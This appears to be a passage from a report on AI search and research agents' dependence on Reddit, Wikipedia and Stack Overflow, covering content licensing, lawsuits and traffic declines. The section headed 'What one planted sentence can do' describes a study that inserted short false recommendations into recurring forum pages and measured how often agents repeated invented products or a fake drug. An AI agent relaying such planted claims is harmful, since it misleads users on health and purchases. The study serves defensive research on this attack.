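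In at least 10 of the 11 question groups, each agent retrieved at least one user-written page for two or more questions. STORM had 163 such pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 of them, so a false comment on one of those pages could reach users of both agents. Gemini cited 102 pages that recurred in this way. Questions about weight-loss supplements returned almost no recurring user-written pages, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominated the results.

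Political questions are a useful comparison because parties publish their own positions. Mochizuki and colleagues wrote 20 questions about policy and ideology and applied each to nine Japanese and five US parties, for a total of 280 questions. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all with web search, each question five times and collected 4,200 answers on 4 September 2025.

The researchers sorted the cited pages by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish on the site. In Japan, about 61 to 63% of citations went to the website of the party in question, compared with 44% for the OpenAI model, 28% for Claude and 27% for Gemini in the United States. Sites where people can publish freely received from 7.2% of citations for the OpenAI model on Japanese questions to 30.9% for Gemini on US ones.

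Mochizuki and colleagues summarise the low-barrier share as about 30%, which matches only the top of that range. The category includes personal blogs and other sites that their owners control, as well as community sites. The wording of the answers tended to match low-barrier pages less closely than party or government pages, so the low-barrier pages cited often had a weak influence on the answer. The study measured how exposed the answers were to manipulation but did not look for actual manipulation.

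Both studies found that Google's product relied more on open sites than OpenAI's did. Reliance on these sites also depends on the subject, since an official source exists for a party's tax policy but not for the best brunch in Detroit.

### What one planted sentence can do

Zhang and colleagues then tested what would happen if someone added a false recommendation to one of the recurring pages. They simulated this without posting anything on the web, using software placed between the agent and the search engine. When the chosen page appeared in the results, the software added about 13 words promoting an invented product, restaurant or service. Otherwise, it left the results unchanged.

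In one run, Co-STORM's report recommended an invented restaurant in Austin alongside real ones and linked to the altered Reddit thread.

Two separate events have to happen before a report names the invented item. The search has to return the altered page, which the researchers call exposure, and the agent then has to include the item in its report. No report named an invented item without exposure, so the overall rate is the product of the two:

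P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention given exposure)

Co-STORM encountered the altered page in 60.6% of runs, and its report named the invented item in 50.6% of those runs, or about 31% of all runs.

| Agent | Altered page returned | Item named, when the page was returned | Item named, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

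According to the paper's abstract, agents cited the planted content in 38 to 51% of reports. In the results, however, those figures are how often agents named the item once the page had been returned. Across all reports, between 22% and 37% named it.

For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that had come up most often in records of that agent's own searches. An outsider without those records would probably choose less well, so the exposure figures are close to the highest a single page could reach. Results also varied by subject. Even after seeing the altered page, the agents named an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30% of reports.

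Giving the agents whole Reddit threads instead of snippets did not solve the problem. The planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of what they read, but the reports still named the item in 30% to 53% of the runs in which an altered thread appeared, and in 18% to 31% of all runs. This test altered three pages per topic, so its overall rates are not directly comparable with those in the table.

After an early draft of the study became public, moderators of a subreddit about supplements reported that people were already planting text there for AI systems to find. The researchers then invented a compound and tested the Co-STORM agent on 460 questions based on posts in such communities, many of them about substances that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved. The planted text reached the agent for 99 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports mentioned the fake compound. That is 10% of all the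 questions and 46.5% of those where the text reached the agent.

The rate was lower than in the main experiment because the questions were more varied, so searches returned the altered page less often. But suggesting a nonexistent drug to one user in ten would still be a serious failure, particularly if someone were selling a product under that name.

The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small model now more than two years old, and stronger models may be less likely to accept an unfamiliar name. The researchers did not run the planting test on the commercial agents, because that would have required putting false posts on the live web. They also did not measure whether such posts would survive moderation long enough for a search engine to index them, or how the search results would change over time.

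Liu and colleagues posted test material on real sites, but their experiment answers only some of these questions. Eight of the ten AI search services cited posts about an invented subject within a week, and some citations continued after the researchers deleted the posts. Far fewer cited their posts on a subject people had already written a lot about. They also found that Reddit was stricter than most sites about deleting posts from new accounts.

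### Defences

The simplest defence is to stop using community sites. Zhang and colleagues blocked all eight sites in Co-STORM, which made the attack impossible there. The agent did not search further to replace the blocked pages. It retrieved 10.2 pages per question, down from 12.5, and cited 12.9 sources, down from 14.9.

The reports' quality score fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. A language model scored them on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The researchers consider the measure insensitive, because it mostly reflects how well the agent's model writes and may miss the value of first-hand experience. The scoring also did not check whether the advice was correct, so it could not show whether blocking the threads made the reports more or less accurate.

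The measured loss from blocking was very small, although the abstract says that blocking degrades the reports. The stronger objection is that blocking a list of sites removes honest advice along with planted advice, and misses places that are just as open. For example, the unaltered reports on cancelling an Xfinity internet contract cited a customer forum on Xfinity's own website, which was not among the eight listed sites. OpenAI Deep Research cited almost no community pages, which shows that a commercial product can do without citing them, but doesn't show what its users lose.

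Another option is to screen each passage before the agent reads it. The researchers tried three statistical methods that measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Such filters can catch some attacks on retrieval systems, because text tuned by an algorithm often looks garbled. Here the planted text was more fluent than ordinary comments, so rejecting odd-looking text would have removed honest users' posts first. The three methods scored between 0.62 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation.

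The researchers did not test whether a language model could spot planted passages by reading them. They only estimated that this would take 7 to 11% more model calls if the agent screened only user-written pages, and 33 to 61% more if it screened everything. Their finding that screening fails therefore applies only to the statistical methods, which need less computation. A developer could reasonably use a language model to screen pages for health or financial questions, but would need evidence that it works.

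Checking the finished report did not work either. The researchers measured how similar each altered report was to the clean report on the same question, and how similar clean reports on different questions from the same topic group were to each other. On one measure, where 1 means identical, the altered reports scored 0.86 to 0.89 and the clean reports scored 0.72 to 0.80. One added recommendation hardly changes a 500-word report. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been fairer, but any test of this kind needs a clean copy, which a developer would not normally have.

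Other proposals aim to change the mix of sources. Mochizuki and colleagues suggest that developers set target shares for each type of publisher by subject and let users adjust the balance. They accept that more official sources are not always better, since a manufacturer's website is a poor guide to a product's faults. Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how much any one site can contribute and giving less weight to very recent posts by ordinary users. They did not test either measure, and they warn that a limit on each site could make answers worse when all the useful evidence is on one specialised site.

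## Who pays for access, and what can be taken free

AI developers can often take community text for free, but several large ones pay anyway. The money may buy permission, which matters only where the law would otherwise forbid the use. It may buy fast and reliable access, such as a live feed of changes instead of a crawler that the site keeps blocking. A developer may also hope that paying will keep the site running and people writing there for years. But no seller can guarantee future text, because the contract does not bind the volunteers who write it.

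### Wikimedia Enterprise

Nobody has to buy permission to reuse Wikipedia's text, because the licence allows commercial reuse on certain conditions. Editors keep the copyright in what they write, so the Wikimedia Foundation could not sell an exemption from those conditions. The Foundation instead sells delivery of the text through Wikimedia Enterprise. A customer can request the latest version of one article, download a whole language edition from a copy refreshed every hour, or receive edits as a continuous stream. Everyone else can use the free bulk copy, which comes out twice a month.

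The stream matters most for retrieval. When a volunteer reverts a false population figure for Tarnbeck, a customer on the stream gets the correction almost at once. A company using a free copy made before the revert could serve the false number for two weeks. Enterprise also delivers references linked to the passages they support, along with scores that estimate how badly an article needs sources and how unreliable its existing ones are. Developers who strip out the footnotes lose this information.

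Google became Wikimedia Enterprise's first paying customer in 2022, and the Internet Archive got the service free. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity joined the public list of partners in January 2026 (*Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement*, 2026). In *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*, Wright (2026) described these companies as paying to train new models on Wikipedia. The Foundation describes the sale more narrowly, as reliable, high-volume access to text that customers may use for training, search or anything else the licence permits.

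Enterprise brought in $3.2 million in the 2022–23 financial year and $3.4 million in the next, according to The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper. Revenue then rose 148% to $8.3 million in the year to June 2025. That year ended before the January announcement, but customers can stay anonymous, so some of the five companies may already have been paying.

Wikimedia Enterprise had 13 commercial customers in June 2025. Its revenue averaged about $640,000 per customer, but this is a poor guide to what a large developer pays, because the Wikimedia Foundation's count includes customers who paid in kind or were only trying the service out. The terms of the paid plans are not public, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*. Enterprise cost $4.4 million to run that year and made a profit of $3.9 million, which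 covered its earlier losses and left it $646,000 ahead since 2022.

The Foundation does not want to depend on these customers. A policy from May 2025 caps Enterprise at 30% of the Foundation's annual revenue, so that most of the money keeps coming from small donors. At the Foundation's current revenue, the cap is about $62 million, more than seven times what Enterprise earned. Staff also review paying customers for human rights risks, and the board hears in advance about unusually large or sensitive contracts.

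### Reddit's contracts

Reddit's users also own what they write, but the user agreement gives the company a permanent licence that it can pass on. Reddit can therefore sell permission to use posts as well as access to them. In 2023 it started charging heavy users of its API (the channel through which other programs request data) 24 cents per 1,000 requests. Thousands of subreddits closed temporarily in protest, mainly because the price would shut down popular apps that outside developers had built for reading Reddit. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, defended the charge partly by arguing that Reddit should not give its data to the world's largest companies for free.

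According to Reddit's prospectus for its 2024 stock market listing, the company signed data contracts in January 2024 worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years, and expected at least $66.4 million of that in 2024. Reuters reported that Google was paying about $60 million a year. OpenAI signed in May 2024 for an undisclosed sum. Both deals provide live, structured access through Reddit's API, and both companies agreed to supply Reddit with AI tools in return.

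Reddit's later accounts don't list data sales separately, but include them in "other revenue", which, according to its annual reports, also covers Reddit Premium subscriptions and virtual goods. Other revenue was $43 million of a total $805 million in the second quarter of 2026, and $48 million in the third. Over the four quarters to September, it was about $165 million, roughly 5% of total revenue. In 2023, before the Google contract, it was only about $15 million. Most of the current figure therefore probably comes from data sales, but counting all $48 million as AI income would overstate that income.

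On 30 July 2026 Reddit reported quarterly sales well above forecasts but disappointed investors by announcing no new data deal. Its shares fell 21% the next day, the steepest one-day drop since the listing, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Analysts also pressed Huffman about user growth and unstable traffic from Google search, so the fall does not measure what the market thinks a contract is worth. Rijo reported that Reddit's other revenue then grew faster, by 35% year on year in the third quarter compared with 24% in the second. The growth could come from smaller data customers, rising payments under old contracts, or subscriptions.

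Reddit's January 2024 contracts end by January 2027 unless the parties extend them. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Reddit was discussing a new arrangement with Google and was considering prices that rise as its posts become more important to AI answers. Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, told Bloomberg in July 2026 that the landscape had changed greatly in two years. Reddit's executives now want AI companies to pay a fee and to have their chatbots name Reddit as the source and send users to the site.

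Each side can hurt the other. Reddit could let the Google contract lapse and block Google's crawler, but Google has long used the same crawler for ordinary search and AI Overviews, so Reddit would risk losing the search visitors its advertising depends on. ChatGPT's citations of Reddit fell sharply within weeks in August 2026, whatever the cause, and a buyer whose product can change its sources that quickly is well placed to question a price that rises with use.

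### Stack Overflow and its contributors

Stack Overflow sold Google and OpenAI access to its content in 2024 through a product called OverflowAPI, and did not publish the prices. OpenAI agreed to credit the site when ChatGPT used its answers.

Some contributors objected when Stack Overflow announced its deal with OpenAI in May 2024. They had answered questions for free and disliked seeing the company sell their answers to the maker of a competing product. Several tried to delete their best answers or replace them with protest messages. Moderators restored the text and suspended some accounts, because the site's rules forbid users to destroy useful posts. The protesters could not legally withdraw their work either, because everyone who posts on the site grants an irrevocable Creative Commons licence.

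In July 2024 the company moved its free bulk copies from the Internet Archive to its own site and required people who downloaded them to agree not to train language models on them. Critics replied that the open licence forbids distributors from adding such restrictions, and volunteers kept uploading copies to the Internet Archive. The dispute showed that openly licensed text is difficult to sell because a rival needs only one lawful copy.

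Access also can't replace missing contributors. Google and OpenAI may have excellent access to the archive, but their contracts cover only what the community writes, and users now add very little. A programmer who has trouble with a tool released this autumn will find little help in the archive.

### Blocking, scraping and the price

A developer deciding whether to pay for text will compare the price with the cost of taking it without paying, which includes the engineering work, the risk of losing a lawsuit and the loss of a reliable supply of fresh text. Reddit has tried to make taking its text more expensive.

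Websites have long published a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated programs, or crawlers, should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary. In mid-2024 Reddit changed its file to turn away nearly every crawler without an agreement and began blocking those that ignored it. Search engines other than Google soon stopped showing new Reddit posts. In August 2025 Reddit also restricted the Internet Archive, because it had found AI companies collecting old Reddit pages from there.

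Network companies can enforce such choices better than a text file can. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. It also offered a system that sends a crawler a price and delivers the page only if the crawler pays. Reddit and Stack Overflow supported the change. Such blocks work well against crawlers that identify themselves, but a scraper that sends its requests through thousands of home internet connections is much harder to tell apart from ordinary readers.

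When blocking fails, Reddit goes to court, but its choice of claims is unusual. Under US copyright law, only the owner of a work or someone with an exclusive licence can sue for infringement. Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts and give the company a non-exclusive licence, so it has to find other legal grounds for controlling the text.

Reddit sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in a California state court in June 2025. It alleged that Anthropic had broken the user agreement, burdened Reddit's servers and enriched itself unfairly, and that its bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped them. Anthropic disputed the claims and moved the case to a federal court, arguing that Reddit was really making a copyright claim. Reddit asked for the case to return to state court. Whether the claims are really about copyright is central to the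 dispute, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. In May 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the original claims of X, the social network, against the scraping firm Bright Data partly for this reason. He was concerned that X was trying to create a private copyright system over its users' posts.

In October 2025 Reddit brought a different kind of case in New York against Perplexity, an AI search company, and three firms that collect search results in bulk: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit alleged that the three firms took its posts from Google's results pages by getting around Google's protections against bots. It relied on a US law that forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Reddit also said that it had published a test post as a trap, which only Google's search engine could reach, and that Perplexity could reproduce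 the contents within hours.

Perplexity answered that it summarises Reddit discussions and cites them, and does not train models on them. It called the suit a show of force in Reddit's negotiations with Google and OpenAI. Both statements can be true, since a company that sells access has reason to pursue those who get it free. Reddit's case is legally difficult because the access controls belonged to Google and the posts belonged to Reddit's users. If the case succeeds, Reddit will be in a much stronger position to charge for its data. If it fails, any developer could obtain much of Reddit through a search engine, and a contract would add only speed and completeness.

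### Really Simple Licensing

A small site cannot negotiate with Google or sue Perplexity. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is meant to let any site state its terms in a form crawlers can read. Its organisers launched it in September 2025 with support from Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and Quora, among others, and published the first full version that December.

A site adds a line to its robots.txt file pointing to a second file that sets out what each use costs. The site can allow search indexing but forbid AI training, ask for credit, or charge each time a crawler takes a page or a model uses it in an answer. The full version also has an option, developed with the non-profit Creative Commons, to ask users to contribute to the site's upkeep. A linked organisation, the RSL Collective, offers to negotiate and collect payments for many sites at once, as music societies do for songwriters.

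Publishers adopted the RSL standard far more readily than AI developers did. No large developer had committed to paying under it when the full version came out. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which deliver web pages for other sites, said they would support it, and they can block crawlers that have no licence. Even without their support, an RSL file makes it harder for a developer that has read the terms to claim it did not know them. Charging for each answer would be much more difficult, because only the developer can see how often its model used a page.

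### What Wikipedia's licence requires

Wikipedia's licence (Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0) requires people who share the text to give credit, link to the licence and say whether they made changes. Any adaptation they share must carry the same terms. Wikipedia accepts a link to the article as credit.

The licence exempts uses covered by a copyright exception, such as fair use in the United States, from these conditions. If training on web pages is fair use, a developer can train on Wikipedia without crediting anyone. If training does need permission, the conditions apply, and a court would have to decide whether a model's weights are an adaptation of the articles. If they are, the developer might have to release the model under Wikipedia's licence, which developers of leading commercial models would not want to do.

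Copyright also protects wording but not facts. It doesn't restrict a chatbot from giving Tarnbeck's population, 9,106, in its own words, whether the chatbot learned the number in training or just fetched it from Wikipedia. But a chatbot that reproduces two of Wikipedia's paragraphs on the town's history is copying protected text.

Enforcing the licence would be difficult even then. The Foundation does not own the articles, so any claim would belong to the editors. A long article may have hundreds of editors, many using invented names and each holding rights to a few sentences. In the United States, the author of an American work normally has to register the copyright before suing. These obstacles help explain why the Foundation has focused on access contracts and on arguing about how courts should interpret fair use.

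### New York Times v. OpenAI

American courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. A use with a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to be fair. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled in favour of AI developers on training. One found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The other ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but warned that developers would often lose if authors proved that machine-written books were flooding their market. Neither ruling binds the court in New York.

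That court has the largest collection of cases. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and in April 2025 the courts combined the newspaper's case with about a dozen others before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. He had not ruled by mid-November, when Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The publishers argue that training is unlicensed copying that produces competing products. OpenAI and Microsoft reply that the models learn from the articles instead of reproducing them.

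The US government sided with OpenAI in a court filing on 1 September. The United States (2026) argued that constraining the development of language models through a misreading of fair use would hold back science and American prosperity. Its lawyers asked the court to judge each use separately, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's summary, *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. Copying text to train a model would then normally be fair, whereas the court would still have to examine what the finished product publishes. The filing carries no legal force, but it appears to be the government's first in the wave of lawsuits over AI training, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

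The Wikimedia Foundation drew a similar line and went further in its brief of 29 October, which supports neither party. As Rijo (2026) describes in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, the Foundation argued that training is likely to be fair use. It also argued that copying a page from a website should not count as a "use" under copyright, so a court should look at what the copier does afterwards. But it said a chatbot that fetches pages and reproduces their text in its answers is likely to go beyond fair use, and so should follow the licence of the site it copies from.

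The position fits the Foundation's interests. It builds machine-learning tools, and its supporters run archives and mirrors that depend on free copying, so a broad ban on scraping or training would hurt them. Wikipedia loses most when a chatbot gives readers an article's content and they never see the source. Because Wikipedia gives its text away, a ruling on retrieval would mainly restore credit, whereas it could bring the New York Times a fee for every answer.

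The gain for Wikipedia might still be small. Many chatbot answers already rephrase a page and link to it, and a rephrased fact needs no licence. The Foundation's argument is strongest when an answer copies whole passages without a link. Courts would also have to decide how closely a summary can follow the original before it counts as reproduction, and for a 200-word answer drawn from five pages that will often be a matter of opinion.

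Publishers and their allies reject the Foundation's concession on training. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told the court that training has no transformative purpose, that such a purpose would not settle the matter, and that developers already buy licences for training. If a working market for those licences exists, a developer that copies without paying deprives the owner of a sale, and the fourth fair use factor counts against the developer.

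Sag (2026), a law professor who supported neither party, took the other side on this point in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*. He argued that a licence bought to get access or avoid a lawsuit does not prove that a wider market exists, and that developers could not license text at the scale of the internet. But he accepted that it may matter whether a developer obtained the text lawfully.

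Wikipedia's and Reddit's contracts support Sag's position more than the Copyright Alliance's. Wikimedia Enterprise's customers pay for text that anyone may copy for free, so their payments cannot be evidence of a market for permission. Reddit sells both permission and a live feed, and its published figures do not separate the two. Contracts with newspapers that own their articles better support the publishers' position, although many also include access to archives or prominent links.

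On the opposing side, Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) argued that courts should count what society loses when AI products weaken the sources they draw on, and it also used Wikipedia as its example. The Foundation agrees about the danger but wants a narrower remedy. OpenAI has challenged some of the evidence of harm. According to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had not disclosed that they had funded a key study, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study after the court granted OpenAI's motion.

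If Stein adopts the Foundation's position, developers could keep training on Wikipedia, Reddit and Stack Overflow without a copyright licence, and the sites' bargaining power would come from retrieval and their ability to block access. If he holds that training needs permission, Reddit and Stack Overflow could charge more, because both can grant permission on behalf of their users. Wikipedia's editors could rely on their licence, which requires credit and sharing but not a fee.

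### The European opt-out

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive includes an exception for this kind of copying. Article 4 allows anyone, including companies, to copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, which the directive calls text and data mining. The exception does not apply if the rights holder has reserved the right to such copying, which for text on the web must be done in a machine-readable way.

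The EU's AI Act builds on the same rule. Since August 2025, companies that place general-purpose models on the European market have had to keep a policy for finding and respecting these reservations, and to publish a summary of their training data. Developers who sign a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025 also commit to obeying robots.txt. A robots.txt file, which is only a request in the United States, can therefore have legal weight in Europe, and an RSL file might too.

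It is less clear that the opt-out helps volunteer communities. The right to opt out belongs to the rights holder, who on all three sites is the user who wrote the post, and it is unclear how far a platform can opt out on users' behalf. Creative Commons says that its licences do not count as an opt-out. Unless someone opts out separately, a developer can therefore mine Wikipedia under the exception without triggering the licence, much as it could in the United States if training is fair use.

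The exception may not cover everything that happens in training. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. The court found that the model had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them, and that storing them this way went beyond text and data mining. Wikipedia articles could raise the same issue, since developers have trained on them repeatedly and popular passages exist in many copies. The rule on retrieval is also unsettled, because Article 4 covers copying for analysis, while a chatbot that reprints a retrieved passage is publishing it.

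### Who receives the money

The Wikimedia Foundation spends its Enterprise revenue, along with donations, on servers, staff and grants. Reddit's data revenue ultimately benefits the company's shareholders, and Reddit made a profit of $283 million in the third quarter of 2026. Stack Overflow's data revenue goes to a Prosus-owned business that was still losing money in the 2025 financial year.

Contributors receive no share of these payments, and equal shares would be small. Enterprise's $3.9 million profit comes to $14 or $15 for each Wikimedia volunteer, depending on the estimate of how many there are. Reddit's other revenue over the past four quarters comes to about $1.30 for each of its 130 million daily users. Equal shares would also make little sense, since a few thousand people write and check much of the material that would be useful to a model.

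Users agreed to this arrangement in the sites' terms, many of them years before anyone was selling text to AI developers. Reddit's user agreement now mentions AI training. In March 2024, a week before its shares began trading, Reddit disclosed that the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into its sale of users' posts for training AI.

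## Readers, server load and the supply of volunteers

Contributors get no share of what AI developers pay, so the sites have to attract them in some other way. Most new contributors come to read a page and end up changing it.

### From reader to contributor

Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026), in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, describe the cycle behind Wikipedia's growth. Editors write articles, Google shows them in search results, and a few of the people who click start editing. Others see a fundraising banner and give money. Better pages then draw more readers. Reddit and Stack Overflow grew in much the same way, but showed their readers advertisements instead of appeals for donations.

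AI answers can interrupt this cycle at several points. Suppose someone who grew up in Tarnbeck looks up its population. On Wikipedia she sees an outdated number near an edit button, and she may well correct it. A chatbot can give her the same number without an edit button or banner, and she may never learn that a volunteer wrote it. The damage goes further on Stack Overflow, because a programmer who asks a chatbot in private never posts the question, so volunteers can't answer it and the next programmer with the same problem finds no page.

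Audience size seems to matter to contributors. After the Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia in 2005, the economists Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found that contributors outside the block, who could still edit, cut their contributions by about 43%. Those contributors suddenly lost many readers and fellow editors, so the result is a poor guide to the effect of a slow decline in visits.

Extra readers don't automatically become editors. The number of regular editors on English Wikipedia fell by more than a third between 2007 and 2013, while readership was growing. Researchers traced much of that fall to other editors and automated tools increasingly reverting newcomers' first edits. Tarkowski and Valdelli write that when a social media post sends a crowd to an article, editors still tend to lock the page or revert the changes instead of welcoming the visitors. They also point out that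 nobody has precisely measured how much Wikipedia gained from search. The Wikimedia Foundation nevertheless considers it a central risk that fewer visits will lead to fewer editors and donations.

### Falling visits

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that people had recently viewed about 8% fewer Wikipedia pages than in the same months of 2024. It attributed the decline to generative AI and social media, and warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors (404 Media, *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*).

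The Foundation calculated the 8% fall after correcting its traffic data. Traffic that looked human had jumped in May and June 2025, and the Foundation traced much of it to bots built to avoid detection. It then improved its bot filter and recounted the views from March to August 2025. If the 2024 figures still include bots of that kind, the true fall in human reading was smaller than 8%.

The decline has since steepened. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that human views in the first five months of 2026 were 11.7% lower on average than a year before. The count for May 2026 was 12.4 billion, the lowest monthly count since current records began in 2015.

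A longer series from Wikimedia, which covers all its projects and not only Wikipedia, shows that monthly views rose from 16.0 billion in the year to June 2016 to 19.4 billion in the year to June 2024, then fell to 18.0 billion a year later. Undetected bots may have inflated the peak. When Pew Research Center (2026) analysed Wikipedia's traffic, it added its own filter, dropping any page with less than 5% or more than 95% of its views from mobile devices, because such extremes suggest automated traffic. According to an essay in The Signpost in January 2026, the true human audience was probably smaller than the charts showed, and 177 billion views was about half what Wikipedia should have been getting by then.

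Donations have not clearly fallen yet. The Foundation's revenue rose from about $185 million to about $208 million in the year to June 2025, although that total includes investment income.

Most of the lost visits seem to have come through search engines. According to Tarkowski and Valdelli, search supplied 48% of Wikipedia's human traffic in 2022 and 36% in 2025, and a 22% fall in visits from Google explains nearly all of the overall decline. These figures are not quite consistent, because if search visits had fallen by 22% and nothing else had changed, search would still have supplied about 42% of traffic. Search visits clearly fell, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

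Reddit reported a similar problem a year later. In November 2025 the company still described its search traffic as flat and got about half its traffic from Google, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Reddit* (2025). In October 2026 visits from search engines fell by more than a million a week on average, according to Reuters' *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026). Steve Huffman warned that if this continued, Reddit could lose a low double-digit percentage of its roughly 130 million daily users in the fourth quarter. Daily users in the United States had already dropped 2%, to 50.7 million.

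Huffman blamed Google's AI features, according to *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'* (Southern, 2026). He may be right, but Reddit published no measurement that separates the effect of AI answers from that of Google's ordinary ranking changes. Reddit also has a commercial reason to stress the damage, because its data contract with Google is due for renewal.

Reddit plans to require people to sign in to see most of its content. Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, reported that tests would start in the fourth quarter and that Reddit hoped to deter scraping and target its advertising better. Logged-in and app users account for more than 80% of what the company earns from its audience, according to Rijo, so losing casual visitors would reduce revenue little at first. But a sign-in page would also turn away people who now arrive from a search,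 read a thread and later join.

### Separating AI from other causes

A fall in visits after an AI product appears doesn't show that the product caused it. Researchers therefore subtract the change in visits to similar pages or sites that the product hardly affected. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares monthly visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles and their German versions, and to about 530,000 English articles and their French versions. The comparison relies on the timing of Google's AI Overviews, which were introduced to all US searchers in May 2024 but did not reach the European Union until 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions are mostly in Europe.

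| Edition | Average monthly search visits per article, December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English articles matched with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English articles matched with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Search visits fell in all three languages, so AI Overviews can't explain most of the English fall. The German articles kept 89.2% of their search visits and the English ones kept 84.3%, so the English articles received about 5.5% fewer visits than if they had followed the German trend (84.3 / 89.2 ≈ 0.945). The French comparison gives 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

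This calculation assumes that English and German visits would have followed the same trend without AI Overviews. The researchers tested this by using a false start date of March 2024, and found no significant break there. When they used Japanese articles for comparison instead, the estimated loss was 16.5%, so the result depends heavily on the comparison chosen. The main estimate also averages American readers with others who had no AI Overviews for part or all of the period, so the effect on people who saw them was probably larger. The data end in December 2024, well before the record lows of 2026.

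### Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow was falling long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By then, users were asking roughly 110,000 questions a month, about half as many as at the 2014 peak. The archive already contained answers to many common questions, volunteers closed duplicates, and programmers had other places to ask for help.

The decline then became much faster. Tarkowski and Valdelli put the fall by early 2025 at over 75%. That leaves about 50,000 questions a month if the fall is measured from the 2014 peak, or fewer than 30,000 if it is measured from late 2022. In July 2026 users asked 1,442 questions. They would have asked more than 80,000 that month if questions had kept falling at the earlier average rate of about 7% a year.

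*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and on two mathematics sites. ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China, and it was still weak at mathematics. After ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow changed by an estimated −0.17 on a logarithmic scale relative to the other sites, a fall of 15.6% (1 − e^−0.17). In the version they published in 2024, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated a fall of 25% within six months.

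The pattern of the decline in posts also suggests that ChatGPT contributed to it. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises research showing that posts fell most among newer users and on the most widely used programming languages. The remaining questions are longer and harder. Chatbots were trained on the most text about popular languages, so they could answer beginners' questions about them best. The loss of beginners could matter more later, because some of them would have become the experts who answer hard questions.

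Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, argue that such studies can mistake an old trend for an effect of AI. They compared 26 subreddits where people seek practical advice, on subjects such as law, money or computer faults, with 90 hobby subreddits where a chatbot is a poor substitute. The comparison covered the six months after ChatGPT's launch and the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice subreddits rose by 5.1% relative to the others, and the margin of error ruled out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

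The researchers then repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Subreddits for idle curiosity, such as Explain Like I'm Five, lost about 18% of their posts after the launch, but they had already been losing about 18% a year for at least five years.

The Reddit study's warning applies to any site that was already changing, but it doesn't overturn the Stack Overflow finding. That study measured drift between Reddit communities, and the earlier study had also compared the same weeks across several sites. A decline of 7% a year cannot produce a fall of almost 99% in under four years. Reddit's advice communities may have held up because people wanted several opinions or someone's own experience, while a programmer often needs only code that works.

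### Why the evidence on Wikipedia is mixed

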